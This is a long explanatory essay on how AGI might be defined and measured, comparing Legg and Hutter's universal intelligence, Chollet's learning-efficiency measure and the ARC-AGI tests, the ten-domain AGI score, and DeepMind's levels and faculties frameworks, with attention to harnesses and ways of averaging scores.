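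Even if nobody would choose such contrived machines, they are hard to rule out in principle because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter also call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate each other, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

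A little experimental evidence suggests that the choice of reference machine might not matter much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes a test whose environments were randomly generated programs for one simple reference machine. Minor changes to that machine left the results much the same, but Legg and Veness tried no others, and similar machines are the most likely to give similar results. A good learning program would probably score higher than a random one on any sensible machine. The choice of machine could easily change the ranking of two advanced systems with different strengths, which is the sort of comparison that matters in arguments about whether AGI has arrived.

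### The weight on simple environments

Even with a perfect reference machine, the score would depend mostly on very simple environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

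A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text. Nobody could describe a tax lawyer's work in 12 characters, so this environment would have a weight of less than 10^-30. An agent that went from knowing nothing about tax law to being the best tax lawyer in the world would hardly raise its score, whereas learning to alternate between "up" and "down" might raise it noticeably.

Legg and Hutter could reply that their score is meant to measure a general ability to learn, and that an agent with a very high score would do well in most simple environments and many fairly complex ones. Such an agent could presumably learn tax law too. That seems reasonable for agents near the top of the scale, but a system could also be extremely useful at work and still have an unimpressive score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of a genius who is not very good at simple things. A forecaster who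 wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs could therefore watch this score for years without learning much about that.

### Whether any definition can avoid choosing the tasks

Legg and Hutter hoped that weighting environments by complexity would spare them from choosing tasks according to their own culture or interests. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that no definition of AGI can avoid this choice. It treats AGI as a relation between a system, a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. The system has to satisfy nine axioms to count as an AGI.

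| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Do well enough on nearly all tasks in the chosen mix |
| Adaptivity | Become competent at a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks because of experience with earlier ones |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks in combination if it can do each separately |
| Robustness | Rarely do much worse when a task changes slightly |
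| Autonomy | Pursue broad goals without reprogramming for each one |
| Tool use | Do better with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Be as confident as its success rate warrants |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break safety rules or other constraints |

Some of these axioms are odd requirements for AGI. A system that could do everything perfectly without tools would fail the tool-use axiom, because tools could not improve its performance.

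The main theorem is that a system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof takes a system that is good at one task and bad at another. It passes when the mix contains only the first task and fails when the mix contains only the second. Almost no one would call a mix of one task "general", but the conclusion is right. It also applies to Legg and Hutter's measure, because their weights are one particular mix of tasks, and changing the reference machine changes the mix.

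*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof does not establish this. Suppose an AGI may fail up to 5% of tasks, and a system fails 2%. If 1% of the mix shifts to a task it always fails, its failure rate rises to about 3%, which is still acceptable. The argument in the proof works only when the shift is larger than the failure rate the definition allows.

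The undecidability result relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always tell correctly from another program's code whether it has a kind of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If being an AGI is a kind of behaviour, no program can always tell correctly from a system's code whether it is an AGI. The same theorem rules out a perfect detector of programs that will ever print the word "hello", but anyone can still run a particular program to see what it prints. The theorem also probably does not apply when there is a finite list of tasks with a time limit on each, since an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them.

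So neither result prevents practical testing. If somebody fixes the mix, draws 1,000 tasks from it at random and finds that a system passes 970, the true pass rate is probably between 96% and 98%. *The Relativity of AGI* itself includes a theorem that limits this sampling error once the mix is fixed. It still calls AGI timelines "category errors" because they don't specify the tasks, but a forecaster can specify them.

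### Turning the definition into a test

The worked example uses invented complexities because there is no general way to calculate real ones. Proving that a program is the shortest that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these will run for a very long time without stopping, and Alan Turing proved that no method can always tell which programs will eventually stop. A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows that the complexity is no higher than the program's length, but not how much lower it might be.

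Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they have written a definition, not a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many common ones. William Thomson's absolute temperature scale also relied on something unattainable, a perfect heat engine, but physicists could work out how far a real thermometer departed from that scale. Nobody can work out how far an estimate of universal intelligence is from the true value.

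The usual way round the problem is to count the time a program takes as well as its length, so that a computer can calculate the complexity. José Hernández-Orallo had already used this approach in the late 1990s for the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. For example, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores. However, researchers later found that fairly simple specialised programs could do well on IQ tests, so a good score on such questions does not show that a machine has general intelligence.

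Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for people, animals and machines, however fast or slow they were. Their "anytime" test adjusts to the subject's level, and an examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It uses a limited number of environments, with a limited number of rounds in each. They also left out environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its rewards, as happens in draughts when a player will lose whatever they do. The choice of reference machine still affects the score, though they expected it to matter less with more environments and rounds.

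Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test, without the anytime feature, to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action is likely to bring. Each subject moved around three to nine cells along with two characters, Good and Evil. Good left rewards in the cells it visited, Evil left penalties, and both followed repeating patterns. The subject had to work out which was which. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and an agent moving at random would average 0.

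The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, so the test measured some kind of difficulty. But the researchers had picked the best of 400 settings for Q-learning, and their approximation of complexity was crude. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and concluded that the scores did not reflect the real difference between it and people. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the same team proposed a more realistic way to weight environments, the "Darwin-Wallace distribution". The project ended in December 2011.

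### The missing human score

The average of 0.237 is a kind of human-level mark, but if reaching it were enough for AGI, AGI would have arrived by 2011. Legg and Hutter did not give a human score on their own scale. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score as high as people.

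Universal intelligence gives forecasters a target, which is an agent that can collect rewards in a very wide range of environments. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, it also gives them a scale. But nobody knows what a typical person would score, which would be the threshold, and nobody can calculate the score of today's best AI system, so forecasters can't measure how far it has to go.

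## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter were willing to call a giant table of ready-made answers intelligent if it collected enough reward, but François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, was not. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like. He would instead measure how efficiently the machine learns something new.

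### How developers buy skill

Developers can make a program skilled by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it an enormous amount of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

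Chollet points out that even a very simple program could master a video game with unlimited practice. The program could store every situation it met along with a good response. In a new situation, it would copy the response from the most similar stored one. Mastering the game this way would not make the program any better at learning anything else.

People who play chess well are probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and whatever helped them learn it would help them learn other things. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way. If an engineer solves a question from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence is the engineer's. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

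How efficiently a system learned a task doesn't matter to someone who just wants the task done, as Chollet accepts. A hospital that needs software to read scans accurately has little reason to care how many scans it was trained on. But developers can't build in skill at a task they haven't thought of, and a general system is supposed to handle such tasks too.

### The definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Leaving out some details, the score for one task is:

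score = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The overall score is an average over all the tasks in the scope, with more weight on tasks that people value more.

The scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet thinks Legg and Hutter were wrong to include every computable environment, because even human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are so bad at finding the longest route that a very simple rule does better. He would limit the scope to tasks that people can learn and care about.

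Priors are the task-relevant information built into the system, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. A system with priors of 0.2 starts with a fifth of the solution.

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much the test differs from the practice. It is 0 when the shortest rule that works during practice also works in the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label numbers as true or false. During practice, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "positive numbers are true", but this rule mislabels the test number, −0.1, which is true. A system that copied the label of the nearest number it had seen would get it right.

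Suppose, with invented numbers, that two learners reach the same skill, 0.9 out of 1, at a task whose shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits. The fast learner needs ten examples and gets 80 useful bits from each, for a total of 800. The slow learner needs a million examples with an average of 0.08 useful bits each, for a total of 80,000. The total can exceed the length of the solution because Chollet counts the same information again each time a system meets it without having absorbed it. A million examples also leave less in the test that is new to the learner, so the generalisation difficulty is lower. A third system needs no examples because an engineer has built in the whole solution.

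| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| A million examples | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.001 |
| Solution built in | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same score on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner scores about 400 times as high as the slow one.

Chollet doesn't claim that this is the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right, since a doctor who could diagnose almost anything but had lost the ability to learn would still strike most patients as intelligent.

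Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate the score of a real system. He therefore designed a test that approximates the idea.

### ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles

The test was called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and is now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few example pairs of grids, then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off.

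Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

People found the puzzles fairly easy. They took an average of about 30 seconds on each, and at least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle, although Chollet had not yet tested a large sample of the public. Machines did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in 2023 was 30%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the competitions. In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5%, with programs that trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, a model that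 reasons at length before it answers, scored much higher.

### ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to test how well the new reasoning models handled more complex puzzles. The puzzles still used grids but combined several rules or applied them in sequence. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, and the designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public to make sure every puzzle could be solved.

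The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*. The competition limited entrants' computing power. Outside the competition, ARC Prize (2025) recorded 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, at $30 per puzzle.

Newer entries have surpassed those scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's competition with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. One of the leading entries ran an openly available model on four modest graphics chips for twelve hours and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes that result to many small design choices rather than any single one.

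By then ARC Prize had already moved on, because it believed that AI companies had found a way to gain skill at grid puzzles through large amounts of training. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how this can happen. A model generates puzzles similar to the published ones, solves them, checks its answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the secret test puzzles will be really new to it. Suggestive evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The grids contained only numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither the test nor any colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

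### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click cells. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the player has to experiment. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. An AI system's score for the level is that baseline divided by the system's own number of moves, squared. If the baseline is 10 and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels have more weight, and thinking between moves doesn't count as a move.

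This is closer to Chollet's definition than the grid puzzles were, because it measures how much experience a system needs. The best models scored almost nothing at first. These are the top official scores at various points in 2026, from ARC Prize's own minimal set-up:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
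| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

### The GPT-6 Astra result

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort on a private set of games.

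| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

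With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the organization, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

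ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

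### Whether the score belongs to the model or the system

The adapter lets Astra keep its train of thought but can't play games, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness too much credit for the 99.9%. Playing in the standard harness is a bit like playing chess while forgetting all your thoughts after every move, except what you wrote down.

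OpenAI had complained about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe how the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of long games. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses these changed settings in ChatGPT, so the higher score is a better guide to what its customers get.

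Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13% and 38% on the same public games with other setups, scored 95.35% this way, although the harness reran games with low scores and kept the better attempt.

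ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for official scores because their designers can build in strategies for particular games. A harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games supports this concern. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The high score may reflect the researchers' insight as much as the model's ability.

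Chollet's formula can distinguish these cases. If the harness is part of the system, anything in it that helps with a particular game counts as priors and lowers the score. A general-purpose memory contains almost nothing about any particular game, so it barely lowers the score. On that reasoning, 99.9% is the fairer measure of how well Astra learns, and 62.7% shows how well it learns with a handicap that people don't have. Neither figure describes the model alone, since a model can't play without software around it.

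A forecaster therefore has to name the system as well as the test. A prediction that AI would match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 came true for Astra with the adapter but not in the standard harness. The gap may shrink as companies build the best general ideas into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, a technique that outsiders first added to models and OpenAI later built into o1.

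### Whether the goal keeps moving

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice after machines improved, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. This looks like a pattern the writer Pamela McCorduck complained about, in which a computer does something that seemed to require thought and critics then decide it wasn't thinking.

Part of the defence is that any test of novelty stops working once its questions are familiar. Exam boards write new papers every year for this reason, and nobody accuses them of changing the standard. But exam boards try to keep testing the same thing, whereas ARC Prize has changed the task from finding a rule in a grid to exploring a game. Faisal reports that its next test will be about inventing new ideas.

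Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a better test would be interactive and would measure how much feedback people and machines needed, so the move to games is easy to defend. The move to invention is harder to justify if the comparison is with ordinary people, because most of them rarely have an idea that nobody has had before. A system could learn everything as quickly as a typical person and still fail a test of invention.

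*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". The goal of matching people's ability to learn has stayed much the same, but the list of things that people can easily learn and machines cannot has kept changing. If nobody could add to that list, either AGI would have arrived by this definition or the test designers would have run out of ideas for new tasks.

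### Whether the definition gives a threshold

In 2019 Chollet wrote that general intelligence is a spectrum and that anyone trying to build it has to choose a scope and a threshold. ARC Prize has since chosen both, defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

Whether an AI meets this standard depends on which humans it is compared with. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If that estimate is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness, and did so on harder games.

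A fair comparison also requires similar priors. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. A strict reading would rule out every large language model, since they have all learned from a vast amount of text. ARC Prize relies on the novelty of the games to make this knowledge useless. That probably works for facts about history, but less well for general knowledge of how games and programs work. Adults have some of that general knowledge too, and nobody knows how to measure how much they or the models have.

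The phrase "any skill" causes the biggest difficulty, because ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of game. A forecaster could choose a sample of human skills, such as driving, cooking and bookkeeping, and ask when one system will learn all of them with as much practice as a typical adult needs. That threshold would be usable, but another forecaster might choose different skills and get a different date.

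Test scores are a poor guide to how far away general AI is. Between March and July 2026, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 7 percentage points. At that rate, it would have taken more than four years to reach 100%, but Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter in September. The new harness explains part of the jump, and the scoring rule may explain some more. Under that rule, a system that needs four times as many moves as people scores about 6%. Halving its moves adds 19 points, raising the score to 25%, and halving them again adds 75 points, raising it to 100%.

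## Definitions that compare machines with people

Chollet compares how efficiently people and machines learn, while most other definitions of AGI compare what they can do. Some of these are based on whether a machine has the full range of human mental abilities, some on how well it performs compared with a sample of people, and some on whether it could do people's jobs. All of these definitions let researchers give people and machines the same tasks, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the people.

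### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides the total score equally among ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
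|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving a competition algebra problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
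| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Saying whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copying out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has several parts, many of them with a pass mark. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 points. To earn them, a system has to score more than 85% on a published test of everyday physics and more than 80% on another of everyday morality, without using search or other tools. A system that scores 84% on the physics test gets no points for common sense. Performance above the pass mark earns nothing extra. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, and a model that solved famous open problems would get the same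 score.

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. Anyone can grade a newer model, but some tasks have no exact pass mark, so two graders may reach different totals.

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, which puts AGI in early 2029. But 10 of the 30 points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and none of them improved between the two models. The forecast therefore depends on these three areas starting to improve.

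The score also depends on how the list divides mental abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities in which storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, so it counts for 20% of the score. If they had kept it as one of nine equal domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

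Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality score to sensing and moving, and the other half to the average of four mental abilities. A system that was perfect at all four but couldn't sense or move would score 50%, compared with 80% if all five abilities counted equally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their own weights are one of many reasonable choices.

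Memory may be the hardest domain to grade. GPT-5 scored zero for storage because it could not keep what it learned from one interaction to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and search tools as workarounds that hide this weakness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can keep notes during long sessions in Codex, the company's coding tool, and search earlier parts of its work. Similarly, a person with amnesia could use a perfect diary to say what happened yesterday. The published tasks require only the right answer, so graders might disagree over whether a note-taking system should get most of the 10 points or none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the definition for leaving the treatment of memory, the weights and the way of combining them to discretion.

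### How the choice of average changes the score

Adding up ten equally weighted scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a system that scores 60 in all ten domains has the same mean as one that scores 100 in six and 0 in four.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A still gets 60, but B gets 0 because one zero makes the product zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, gives low scores even more weight. System C, which scores 95 in nine domains and 10 in the other, gets about 76 with the geometric mean and 51 with the harmonic mean.

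| Way of combining the scores | A: 60 in all ten | B: 100 in six, 0 in four | C: 95 in nine, 10 in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 | 86.5 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 0 | 51 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 0 | 10 |

C beats A by the first two methods and loses to it by the other two.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory, which would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

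Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total, which averages the results of a whole range of means from the harmonic to the arithmetic. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% on this measure, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total.)

These stricter numbers are sensitive to how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores should be 0, because it scored 0 on memory storage, but Fourati reports 16% after replacing that zero with the equivalent of 0.0001%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. No practical test of memory could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, so the 16% doesn't mean much.

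Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. Someone who followed only the geometric mean might see little change for years and then a sudden increase.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities, such as memory or reasoning, by its worst test result in that family. The system reaches a given level only if its score passes a threshold in every family.

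Such rules can give an intelligent person a score of 0. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, earned a degree and wrote several books, but she would have scored 0 for vision and hearing, which would have made her geometric mean 0. A rule with this result is a poor account of what "general intelligence" means, though it might still be a good guide to whether a machine could take over a job that requires sight and hearing.

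The best way to combine the scores depends on what the machine is for. If a company has ten separate jobs that each need one ability, B could take over six of them, but the company might not trust A with any, because A gets 40% of everything wrong. If a single job needs all ten abilities in turn, B can't do it, and A would get through all ten steps less than 1% of the time, because it has a 60% chance of success at each one.

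### Uneven profiles

Real AI systems look more like B than A. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business automation. OpenAI published these and many other results when it launched the model.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
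| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information on the web | 91.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a text command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

The software company Zapier, which runs AutomationBench, said in an announcement reposted by eChai Ventures that no model had previously reached 40%. Zapier gives the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 28.8%, but OpenAI's table gives it 18.1%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found another weakness in Astra, which had a hallucination rate of 51% on the company's knowledge test. This was much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, but a person who made things up that often would soon lose their job in most offices.

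The 56-point gap between Astra's mathematics and automation scores does not measure how uneven Astra is compared with people. Each score is a percentage of one test's questions, and test writers can make those questions as hard as they like. Most adults would score about 0 on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra is far above them on that test. OpenAI's table gives no human score for AutomationBench. Astra would be close to a good office worker's score if that score were 45%, but far below it if it were 100%.

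Machines' abilities are still more uneven than people's. In people, strengths tend to go together. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly learn to move customer records from one program to another. An employer can therefore infer a lot from one impressive result by a person, but the same inference about a machine is much riskier.

This makes partial progress hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. One missing ability might need only a software update, while another might need an idea nobody has had yet.

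If AGI has to match people at everything, it will arrive only when the last ability reaches human level, and by then the others may be far above it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks for this reason. A forecaster using this definition should pay more attention to the abilities that are improving slowly than to the average across abilities.

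### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) prefer to grade AI systems rather than ask whether they are AGI. Their "Levels of AGI" grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows give the level of performance.

| Level | Name | Performance |
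|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary uses that name. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group.

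In the narrow column, voice assistants such as Siri are at Level 2. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the grid that puts Deep Blue at Level 4. In the general column, a system has to reach a level on most tasks, but not all. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at Level 1, or "Emerging AGI", because it was competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks.

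Two people who disagree about whether a system is an AGI may still agree about its level in the grid, because different definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs, which Morris and colleagues say corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at Level 4 and think Level 2 fits many other definitions.

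People will agree on a system's level only if they have the same tasks in mind, though, and Morris and colleagues do not list any. They acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. The word "most" is also vague. A system that is competent at 60% of tasks has probably reached Level 2, but someone could reasonably require 90%.

Level 2 is much harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests, because the system is always compared with people who have the skill. It has to be better at Welsh than half of Welsh speakers, and better at tax law than half of the people who know tax law. No single person is that good at most of the things that people know how to do.

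### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties that they think a general system needs. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

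This list and the one in *A Definition of AGI* both have ten items and draw on psychology, but they differ considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to speed, which Burnell and colleagues measure separately because it depends partly on hardware. Social cognition is a separate faculty in the DeepMind list, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. General knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing are three of Hendrycks's ten domains and supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. None is a separate faculty in the DeepMind list, where general knowledge is one part of memory.

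Researchers would give a system private tests of each faculty and give the same tests to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those adults the system outscores on each faculty. There is no overall score, so nobody has to decide how to average the results across faculties.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be, since the chance is a half for each. Human abilities are related, which raises the figure to one person in eleven if scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A system could therefore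 fall below the median on one or two faculties and still have a better all-round profile than most people.

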